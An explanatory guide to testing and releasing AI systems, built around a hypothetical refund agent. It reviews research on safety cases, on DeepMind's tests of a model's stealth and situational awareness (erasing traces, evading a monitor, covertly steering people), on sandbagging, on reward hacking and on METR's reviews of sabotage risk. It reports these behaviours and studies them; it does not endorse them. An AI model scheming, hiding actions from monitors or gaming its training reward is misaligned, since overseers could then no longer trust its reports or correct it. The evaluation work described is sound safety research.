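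The team used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 set-ups built on freely downloadable models. In the live test that followed, the chosen model raised by 8.82 percentage points the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for human support, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction. Testing all 29 set-ups on real customers would have taken far longer and exposed them to the bad ones.

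Alcobaça and colleagues checked the simulator against real use for four versions of an earlier agent, using 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations per version. The versions' failure scores in simulation correlated strongly with their scores in real use. This is encouraging, but with only four versions, random scores would produce the right order 1 time in 24. Two authors work for the company that makes the simulator.

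The shop would need different measures from Nubank's, because an agent that paid every refund requested would finish nearly all its conversations without human help and have very happy customers. The simulator also doesn't test the real back-end software, so a bug in the shop's payment tool would stay hidden until a later stage.

Simulation is particularly useful for testing faults that the engineers cause on purpose. Suppose the payment tool pays the customer but times out before confirming it. The agent may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. If this timeout happens once in 10,000 live payments, ordinary testing will rarely trigger it, but the engineers can cause it in each of 300 simulated tasks. They can also simulate an out-of-date copy of the refund policy or an order database that returns nothing. Pan and colleagues want such tests to show whether the system detects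 the fault, contains it and recovers. The agent passes if it stops and asks an employee, even if it doesn't complete the refund.

### Trials with people

Testing a claim about what people can do with an AI system requires human participants. For instance, the shop may rely on employees to approve the agent's larger refunds and assume that they will notice the bad ones. It can test this by giving ten employees 100 proposed refunds each, including five bad ones. If they approve most of the bad ones, the approval step offers little protection. Even this trial may overestimate how well employees catch bad refunds, because they will probably read more carefully during the test than when they are busy at work.

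*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial concerning a far more serious risk. The researchers tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that models the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Assessors judged each task without knowing which group the participant was in.

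Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The result doesn't support the claim that the models made success more likely, but it doesn't show that they made no difference. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems likely, and the data are evidence against a very large one. An offline test would have suggested a larger benefit, since leading models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks. But in the laboratory,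 participants had trouble getting accurate answers on one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial's claim and outcome were well stated, but its evidence covers only models from mid-2025. A newer model might make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may have become better at using one. Hong and colleagues put the date in their title and call for further testing as models and users improve. A company releasing a model in late 2026 could reuse the design but would need new results. Getting them is hard because the trial takes eight weeks, and this paper came out almost six months after the last session.

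### Shadow running and replayed conversations

In shadow running, the agent receives each live request and records what it would do, while an employee makes the actual decision. At 20,000 requests a month, the shop can collect 3,000 decisions in under five days without risking any money. A second employee judges every case where the agent and the first employee disagreed. The shop should also check a sample of the agreements, because a good forgery may have fooled both of them.

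This stage tests the claim on current requests, including the latest kinds of fraud. It works best for the agent's first decision in a conversation. If the agent would have asked for a photograph but the employee refused the request, the customer's next message responds to that refusal, and nobody learns how the customer would have answered the agent.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a related method at OpenAI by checking its predictions against real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the team used the same grader to measure how often each kind occurred in live conversations.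 The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the live results, although it had updated the method after the release.

The comparison also shows that attacks are poor predictors of how often a model misbehaves in live use. When the live rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave, was right 54% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour, little better than chance.

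A much simpler forecast, which assumed that nothing had changed since the previous model, was harder to beat. The team had registered the hypothesis that its method would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than this forecast, but the results did not support it. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and for only 3 of the other 9, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

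The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and then found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in the tools. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two environments had matched perfectly.

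If the shop's predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 were too low by a factor of 21, the live rate would be about 1 in 480, more than twice the limit. This is a reason to start small even when the results before release are very good.

### Ask for more evidence when an action is hard to undo

Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk, the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If an agent wrongly pays 50 dollars in 1 task in 1,000, the expected loss is 5 cents a task. If another agent wrongly pays 10,000 dollars in 1 task in a million, the expected loss is only 1 cent, yet most shops would rather avoid the second agent. This measure hides rare disasters because it is an average, and they warn that most AI agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic.

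Whether the shop can reverse a mistake matters as well as its size. A badly worded apology can't be unsent, but it costs very little. Deleting the order database would cost a great deal, unless the shop has a backup and has tried restoring it. The most demanding evidence should go to actions that are both harmful and permanent. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping irreversible actions behind a gate until the controls have proved themselves in live use. For the refund agent, the permissions could grow like this:

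| Permission | If the agent is wrong | Evidence before granting it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a decision for an employee to approve | The employee rejects it | Offline test and trial with employees |
| Issue store credit that is usable after 24 hours | The shop cancels it | The above, plus attacks and simulated faults |
| Pay up to 20 dollars | The money is probably gone | The above, plus shadow running |
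| Pay up to 100 dollars | The money is probably gone | The above, plus a limited release with the 20-dollar cap |
| Pay more than 100 dollars | The loss could be large | None would be enough; an employee always approves |

The second row shows that the shop can sometimes change the action instead of collecting more evidence. A 24-hour delay leaves time for a nightly check to catch a bad credit, but it makes some customers impatient.

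### Widen the release in steps

In a limited release, the agent handles a small share of real requests and makes real payments. The shop should randomly assign each customer to either the agent or its employees, so that it can compare them on similar cases. It should keep each assignment for the whole period, because otherwise a customer whom the agent refuses could write again in the hope of reaching an employee.

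Each step needs a stopping rule. In the table below, the shop goes back to employee approval if the number of unauthorised refunds in a month reaches the figure in the third column. The percentages assume that failures are independent.

| Share of requests | Tasks a month | Stop at | Chance of stopping an agent exactly at the limit | Chance of stopping one at three times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
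| 5% | 1,000 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 25% | 5,000 | 11 | 1% | 88% |
| 100% | 20,000 | 30 | 2% | over 99% |

The first step is meant to catch gross failures at low cost to the shop. In a month at 5% of requests, an agent that wrongly pays 1 request in 100 would reach four bad refunds 99% of the time. It would lose the shop at most about 1,000 dollars on average, compared with up to 20,000 dollars a month at full release. But this step will usually miss an agent with an error rate three times the limit, so a month with fewer than four bad refunds is only weak evidence that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 1,000.

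The shop should also rehearse the rollback while the release is small, by switching the agent off on an ordinary day and timing how long employees take to pick up its cases. If the agent were switched off after full release, employees would have to handle 20,000 requests a month, and they may be out of practice. Srivastava and Sah give the example of insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation system for ten years and stop exercising the independent judgement that the system was first evaluated against.

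### Monitoring and rollback

Live monitoring can stop a bad action before it takes effect or find it afterwards. Pan and colleagues want every tool call and outgoing message to pass through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable, so that bad actions can be stopped in time. Fixed rules at the checkpoint can, for example, block payments above 100 dollars. A second monitor looks for actions that are harmless individually but suspicious in sequence, such as a change of delivery address, a replacement order and a refund. The response should be stronger when the danger is greater, ranging from extra logging to a pause, a request for an employee's approval, or complete isolation of the agent.

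A program can compare each day's payments with the order records overnight to find bad refunds, and an employee can check a sample of the payments the program accepts. The shop can then set a daily trigger alongside the monthly one. At about 670 tasks a day, it might switch off automatic payment after five unauthorised refunds in one day. An agent exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of setting off this trigger at least once in the 90 days. If a change suddenly raised the rate to ten times the limit, the trigger would have about an 80% chance of catching it on the first day. A fraud ring could also cause five bad refunds in a day without any change in the agent, but the shop would want to stop automatic payment then too.

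The committee should set these numbers before release and decide who can turn the payments back on. It should also measure how well the monitoring works. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking the serious actions it missed, the burden of false alarms, the time taken to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions it stopped before they had any effect outside the system.

### An improvement that disappears

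Once a system is live, people want to know whether it is improving, a question Pan and colleagues examine for driverless cars. California requires companies that test these cars on its public roads to report every disengagement, which is an exit from autonomous mode and usually not a crash. Four companies reported 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Extra variation (φ) |
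|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, nearly 28 times as far as Zoox's. Ranking the companies by number of disengagements alone would nearly reverse the ranking by rate.

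To measure the trend, Pan and colleagues assume that the expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where α sets the company's starting rate and β is the monthly change on a logarithmic scale. For Waymo, β is −0.021, or a fall of about 2.1% a month, which would add up to about 22% a year. The usual model for counts, the Poisson model, gives this estimate a standard error of 0.011. If the true rate had been flat, chance would produce a fall at least this steep only about 3% of the time.

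But the Poisson model assumes that the counts vary around the trend only as much as independent random events would. The ratio of actual to assumed variation, φ, should be near 1 if this holds, and for Waymo it was about 2. Pan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of φ, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016. Chance alone would now produce such a fall about 9% of the time, so the already borderline evidence of improvement disappears. They conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI survive the same correction.

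The correction allows for the extra variation but doesn't show what caused it. Waymo may have changed its routes or fleet from month to month. Disengagements are also an imperfect sign of danger, because a car can drive dangerously without anyone taking over.

The shop should divide unauthorised refunds by refund requests, since December will have more of both. It should also check whether many of the unauthorised refunds came from the same source. A fall from 20 one month to 10 the next may mean the agent has improved, but if a single fraud ring was behind eight of the 20 and none of the 10, its absence explains most of the fall.

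### When the evidence expires

All of this evidence is about a particular agent and the customers it had at the time. Srivastava and Sah sketch how confidence in a decision might fade if nobody renews the evidence:

Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀)),

where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, t₀, and λ is the speed at which the evidence ages. If a committee starts at 95% confidence and requires 80%, and λ is 0.05 a month, it should retest after about three and a half months. The value of λ in this example is invented, and measuring it for a real agent would be difficult. Srivastava and Sah offer the formula only as an illustration and point out that evidence often expires suddenly. Their practical advice is to retest at a pace set by how fast things change. In their view, a stable classifier may keep its evidence for years, while an agent in a shifting market may need retesting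 within weeks.

For most changes, the shop knows that something has happened and can repeat the stages that the change affects.

| What changed | Evidence that expires | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Nearly all of it | All, though limited release can be shorter if the earlier stages go well |
| The prompt | Results on the agent's decisions | Offline test, attacks, a few days of shadow running |
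| The refund policy | The answer key and every result based on it | Offline test with a new key, trial with employees |
| The payment tool or its permissions | Results on faults and limits | Isolation checks, attacks on the cap, simulated faults |
| The customers or their requests | The match between test and live use | Offline test on recent requests, shadow running |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends keeping the pre-release tests as a regression set to rerun later. Most repeat evaluations then take little work. But the set goes out of date, so the shop should keep adding cases from live use, especially ones the agent got wrong.

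A change the shop doesn't know about is more dangerous. The supplier may update the model overnight, or fraudsters may discover a wording that works. The shop can run the same 50 requests every night and look for decisions that differ from the usual ones. This test would catch many model updates within a day, long before they showed up in the monthly count. It wouldn't catch the fraudsters, because their wording isn't among the 50 requests, so the shop still needs the nightly check on payments.

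## Argue from the results to the safety claim, and try to break the argument

Suppose the refund agent passes its offline test with no failures in 3,000 tasks. The release committee must still decide whether the agent is safe enough to release. An agent that meets the limit could still lose too much money if the payment tool doesn't enforce the 100-dollar cap or if a faulty product triples the number of refund requests, and the test doesn't check for either.

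A safety case has to argue from the test results to the claim that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power used it long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable before anyone can write the case. The shop has already decided to accept a loss of up to 6,000 dollars in 90 days.

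### Claim, argument and evidence

In the usual structure, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence is facts that people can trust, and the argument is the reasoning that justifies inferring the claim from the evidence. Writers often leave out the argument because it seems obvious to them.

The shop's main claim is that unauthorised refunds will cost it less than 6,000 dollars in the 90 days after release. This claim depends on four smaller claims.

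| Smaller claim | Evidence | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests like last quarter's end in an unauthorised refund | 3,000 clean offline tasks | The grader missed some bad refunds |
| Requests in the next 90 days will be like last quarter's | Shadow running on this month's requests | Fraudsters find a wording that works and share it |
| No task can cost more than 100 dollars | The payment tool's code, and failed attempts to get past the cap | The tool checks each payment but not the total for an order |
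| There will be at most 60,000 requests | Past order records | A faulty product brings in thousands more |

The argument is the multiplication that produces the 6,000-dollar figure, and it needs all four claims to be true. The 3,000 clean tasks support only the claim in the first row, so the main claim could still fail if any of the other three is false.

The entries in the last column are defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in a safety case might fail. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false, as a wave of successful fraud would. Others only weaken the evidence for a claim. For example, if the grader misses bad refunds, the clean run is less convincing. The shop can remove a defeater by changing the system, answer it with new evidence, or estimate the remaining risk and ask the committee to accept it.

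Lee and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI than for a railway signal because developers train a model first and then discover what it can do. They may therefore not know which smaller claims the case needs. Engineers build a signal to a specification and can work through the ways each part might fail.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a paper called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. This avoids the harder task of proving that the model has no such goals. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out its two branches:

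1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing and being able to use facts about language models and about one's own deployment. The argument is sound if both abilities are necessary, because then we only have to show that the model lacks one of them, just as a burglar who needs a key and an alarm code will fail if he lacks one.

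DeepMind relied on published research and a comparison with employees for the first branch. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed at sabotage. DeepMind ran tests for the second branch.

Five of the tests were for stealth. In one, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it, and alter or delete the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring program would miss it. A third measured whether it could steer a person towards a bad decision without being caught. The other two involved strategic rule-breaking and patterns of oversight. Eleven more tests were for situational awareness. In nine of these, the model could finish its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file. The remaining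 two involved a broken tool and information in log files.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the two hardest stealth tests and generally failed the situational-awareness tests. DeepMind published the tests so that others could run them, and listed many of the weaknesses in its own argument.

### What six reviewers found

Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond an early clarification of the main claim and an invitation to comment on the draft. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

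Their first difficulty was that the case left its main terms undefined. DeepMind did not specify how much damage counts as "severe harm", and in another paper it left that judgement to society. The reviewers had to define it themselves, and chose a single incident that causes losses above 1 billion dollars, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case also did not precisely define "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

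The diagram of the argument also made a broader claim than the text. According to the diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text is mostly about harm through scheming. A model that caused a disaster by mistake would refute the diagram's claim but not the text's.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the first branch. DeepMind's comparison with employees rests on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars. In both cases, someone with access to an important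 system made a change that the ordinary checks failed to stop, and doing so took no skill at hiding.

CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant only deliberate, covert harm. That would save the argument by narrowing the claim after a counterexample, although the reviewers also recommend narrowing it. Even the narrower claim looks doubtful, because a saboteur with the same access could submit a similar update and call it a mistake. The saboteur would need some stealth, but probably much less than the most skilled human has.

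The two branches can also fail together. The second branch lets DeepMind show that the model lacks just one of the two abilities, which is enough only if the model needs both. But a prompt may contain the facts that the model would otherwise have to work out for itself, in which case a lack of situational awareness would be little protection. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend arguing that the model lacks both abilities.

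They list 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already named. For example, DeepMind had noted that an AI system may act too fast for human oversight and that economic pressure may weaken that oversight. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable, so a committee reading the case would have to guess how much each weakness matters.

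### Would the result be more expected if the claim were true?

The reviewers judged the tests by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Even an impressive result is no evidence for the claim if it is equally likely either way.

If 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and safe models pass a test 95% of the time while unsafe ones pass 80% of the time, then about 855 safe models and 80 unsafe ones will pass. Of those 935 models, 80 are unsafe, so passing the test lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only from 10% to about 8.6%.

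If unsafe models pass only 10% of the time, 10 of them pass alongside the 855 safe ones, and about 1.2% of the models that passed are unsafe. In general, if unsafe models pass with probability u,

P(unsafe | pass) = 0.10u / (0.10u + 0.90 × 0.95).

| Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is unsafe after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |

Safe models pass equally often in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from how often unsafe models pass. A developer who reports only the pass rate of safe models has therefore left out the most important number. One way to estimate the pass rate of unsafe models is to test positive controls, which are systems with planted flaws.

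The starting figure of 10% is a judgement, and two committee members may disagree about it. They can still agree on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is 95/80, or about 1.2, for the first test and 95/10, or 9.5, for the second. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by this ratio, whatever odds they started with.

Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose an unsafe model would pass each of eleven tests 80% of the time. Eleven independent passes would lower the 10% to about 1.7%. Barrett and colleagues think that DeepMind's eleven situational-awareness tests amount to about three distinct ones, because nine of them turn on the same configuration-file trick. Three independent passes would lower the 10% only to about 6.2%. (The pass rates are invented, and a "pass" here means that the model did not show the dangerous ability.)

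The reviewers graded the evidence from DeepMind's tests in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They did not publish numbers of this kind because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too dependent on each other. For both abilities, they found moderate support for a narrow claim and weak support for a broad one.

| Ability | Moderate support | Weak support |
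|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment |
| Situational awareness | Current models don't reliably discover and lift the constraints in these tasks | They lack the awareness that would matter in deployment |

The broad claims are weaker because the same failures have other possible explanations. A model might fail to edit a configuration file because it is bad at using tools or gives up too easily. A model that lacks awareness in a single session might also build it up over many sessions if it has a memory. Two of the five stealth tests counted slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one of them, which tested steering decisions, models swayed people without being detected 35–56% of the time.

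The same question has different answers for the shop's narrow claim and its broad one. An agent that wrongly pays 1 request in 10,000 completes 3,000 tasks without a failure about 74% of the time, while an agent that wrongly pays 1 in 500 does so about 0.25% of the time. A clean run is therefore about 300 times as likely with the better agent. But suppose the committee worries that fraudsters will discover a new trick next month. The old requests don't contain the trick, so a clean run is just as likely whether or not the agent would fall for it.

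### The system card that might have read the same

nostalgebraist's objection to the system card for Claude 4, that it might have read the same for a deceptive model, is about this ratio. If the objection is right, the ratio is close to 1 and the card's results barely distinguish such a model from a safe one.

nostalgebraist also suspected that Anthropic had kept adjusting the model until it passed most of the tests. If a developer does this, unsafe models will eventually pass about as often as safe ones, and a pass then means very little. Anthropic researchers who worked on the card disputed this description of their process. They also replied that they had tested early snapshots of the model, and that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point along the way. That is a good reply as far as it goes, because many chances to slip up make a clean record less likely for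 a deceptive model. It would be more persuasive with an estimate of how often a model trained to deceive gets through the same series of tests.

They added that they had not intended the alignment assessment as a safety case. One of them thought Claude Opus 4 was safe enough to release because it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That claim needs different evidence from a claim about alignment, so a reader who takes the alignment results as the grounds for release has misunderstood the argument.

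### Set out to show that the system is unsafe

Developers usually write their own safety cases, which creates a conflict of interest because they have a product to release. There is also a risk of confirmation bias, since people who expect a system to be safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. Barrett and colleagues think both problems can weaken the argument. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they propose that reviewers start by trying to show that the system is not safe to deploy.

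One way to try to break a safety case is to write a counter-case, an argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to prove that a disaster will happen. The six reviewers wrote three. In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the abilities were absent, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In the second, they criticised the reliance on human oversight, since AI systems can produce more work than people can realistically review. In the third, they argued that no set of product tests is enough without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes to the model and who can veto a release.

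An employee at the shop could write a counter-case in an afternoon. Suppose someone posts online that the agent accepts late returns from anyone who mentions an illness. On Saturday, 200 customers try it and each gets 100 dollars back. The program that compares payments with order records runs only at night, so the rule that stops automatic payments after five bad refunds in a day has no effect until Sunday. By then the shop has lost 20,000 dollars, more than three times what it was willing to lose in 90 days. Every step is plausible, and nothing in the 3,000 clean tasks rules any of them out. The engineers can respond by running the program every hour, and the employee can then calculate how much fraudsters could take in an hour.

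The main drawback of this approach is that reviewers who look for faults will always find some. In the first counter-case, any one of six arguments could defeat DeepMind's claim if it is strong enough. One is that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which black-box tests can't demonstrate for AI or for aircraft software, so the reviewers also want other kinds of evidence. But a committee that treated every open doubt as a veto would never release anything. It should ask the reviewer what evidence would settle each doubt. If no evidence would, the doubt is as unfalsifiable as the claim "our agent is safe". Barrett and colleagues suggest ways to resolve many of their doubts, such as testing the whole deployed system instead of mainly the model.

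The order of work also affects what reviewers find. The six read DeepMind's paper separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing them, so that the first person to speak would not steer the others. They recommend that reviewers also work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several risk reports that resemble safety cases, and METR has reviewed them with access to unpublished material. The reports cover sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models as of summer 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible".

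METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic's revised report addressed many of these, and the final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. METR still wanted Anthropic to spell out which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they turned out differently. This complaint would apply to most safety cases.

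Another of METR's complaints illustrates the weighing question. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, citing as evidence that people could trick it with planted instructions. METR thought this was barely evidence at all. A model that is excellent at complex tasks might be just as easy to trick, so the observation is about equally likely whether Anthropic's claim is true or false.

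For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but had more doubts about the reasoning. METR agreed or mostly agreed with three of Anthropic's four general claims. It was "uncertain" about the other, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, partly because the model might have recognised the tests as tests.

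METR also found too little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, and the report contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Anthropic also had not specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. METR called this last point minor, but it seems more serious for anyone who wants to know what would have changed Anthropic's mind.

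In its March summary, METR conceded that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about accidents and common misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, because such a model would also have behaved well so far. Anthropic also could not have used this evidence when it decided to release the model.

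METR was less favourable about a different report, in which Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from AI models that automate research and development. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even after allowing for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had again relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys poorly. An inadequately supported conclusion may still be true, so a committee in this position needs better evidence and should not treat the review as proof that the risk is high.

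These verdicts soon become outdated. The May review applies to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and excludes the later Claude Mythos Preview. By August, Anthropic had written another risk report, covering an internal model that the company calls "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. Developers would have to make the argument earlier than release, while they can still stop a dangerous ability from developing. The argument would also be harder to make, because it has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Tests of the latest snapshot show what the model can do today, which further training is meant to change.

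DeepMind's case already had a mild form of this problem, because it was supposed to hold for immediate successors of Gemini 2.5 Pro for up to four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that developers are constantly improving models' ability to plan and to understand their situation, because customers want those abilities, while the safety case depends on the model lacking them. A case for continued training would therefore need a forecast. The developer could predict the model's scores on dangerous tasks after the next stretch of training, and commit to stopping if a score exceeded a fixed value.

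A requirement of this kind could also produce a lot of paperwork that nobody has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later paper by some of the DeepMind reviewers, raises this problem. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but developers now work in a hurry and can have an AI model write a case that merely sounds coherent. The paper proposes that decision-makers should show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. It describes tests for this, but they have not yet been tried on decision-makers.

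A member of the shop's committee could try something similar before she votes. The engineers could ask her what would happen to the $6,000 figure if the payment tool checked the cap on each payment instead of each order. If she can't tell them that one order could then cost the shop several hundred dollars, she isn't ready to approve the release.

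## Decide whether to release

A committee member who understands the argument for release still has to decide how to act on the test result. The shop has already defined three outcomes for its 3,000 test tasks. Zero unauthorised refunds would support the claim, 1 to 6 would be inconclusive, and 7 or more would refute it. Before the test, the committee also has to write down what the shop will do after each outcome, the consequences of a wrong verdict, and who is responsible for it.

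Suppose the shop has bought a smaller competitor and expects 100,000 refund requests a quarter instead of 60,000. An agent exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would then pay 100 unauthorised refunds. At 100 dollars each, they would cost 10,000 dollars, more than the 6,000 the shop had agreed to lose. The committee could tighten the limit to 6 in 10,000 or accept the larger loss. The tighter limit would require about 5,000 test tasks in a row without an unauthorised refund. The committee accepts the 10,000 dollar loss and keeps the test as it is.

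| Unauthorised refunds in 3,000 tasks | Action | Cost if the verdict is wrong | Who signs | Who may override, and on what record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release: the agent pays up to 100 dollars | False pass: about 5,000 dollars in the first month, for an agent at three times the limit | Committee chair | Any member can delay the release for a week, with a written reason |
| 1 to 6 | Restrict and test further: a 20-dollar cap and a fresh test of 8,500 tasks | About 3,800 dollars a week in wages, if the agent does meet the limit | Committee chair | Nobody can raise the cap before the second result |
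| 7 or more | Withhold: an employee approves every refund | False fail: about 7,700 dollars a week in wages | Committee chair and head of customer service | The managing director, for 30 days and with a 20-dollar cap, on a signed record |

The costs assume, as before, that an employee's approval costs 1 dollar and an unauthorised refund costs 50 dollars on average. They also assume that half of all requests are for more than 20 dollars. The cost of the false pass is limited to about a month's losses because live monitoring would very probably detect an agent that bad by then.

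The 20-dollar cap in the middle row comes from the upper confidence bound. After six failures in 3,000 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 0.39%, or 390 unauthorised refunds a quarter. At 20 dollars each, those would cost 7,800 dollars, within the loss the committee accepted. The shop can therefore use the agent under the cap while it finds out more.

If the agent fails at most 2 of the 8,500 tasks in the second test, the shop raises the cap to 100 dollars. With 3 to 14 failures, the 20-dollar cap stays until the engineers bring a new version, and with 15 or more the shop withholds the agent. This version doesn't get a third test. An agent exactly at the limit passes the second test about 1% of the time, so adding that test raises the overall risk of a false pass from 5% to about 6%. But an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes one test or the other about 99% of the time,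 compared with 74% for the first test alone. At 50 cents a task, the second test costs 4,250 dollars, slightly more than the cost of keeping the 20-dollar cap for one week.

The engineers sign only the count of unauthorised refunds, in line with the division of work that Srivastava and Sah recommend.

### Which thresholds a test can settle

The largest AI developers have written rules of the same general form. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version still applied in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well as at release, and the rules call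 for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

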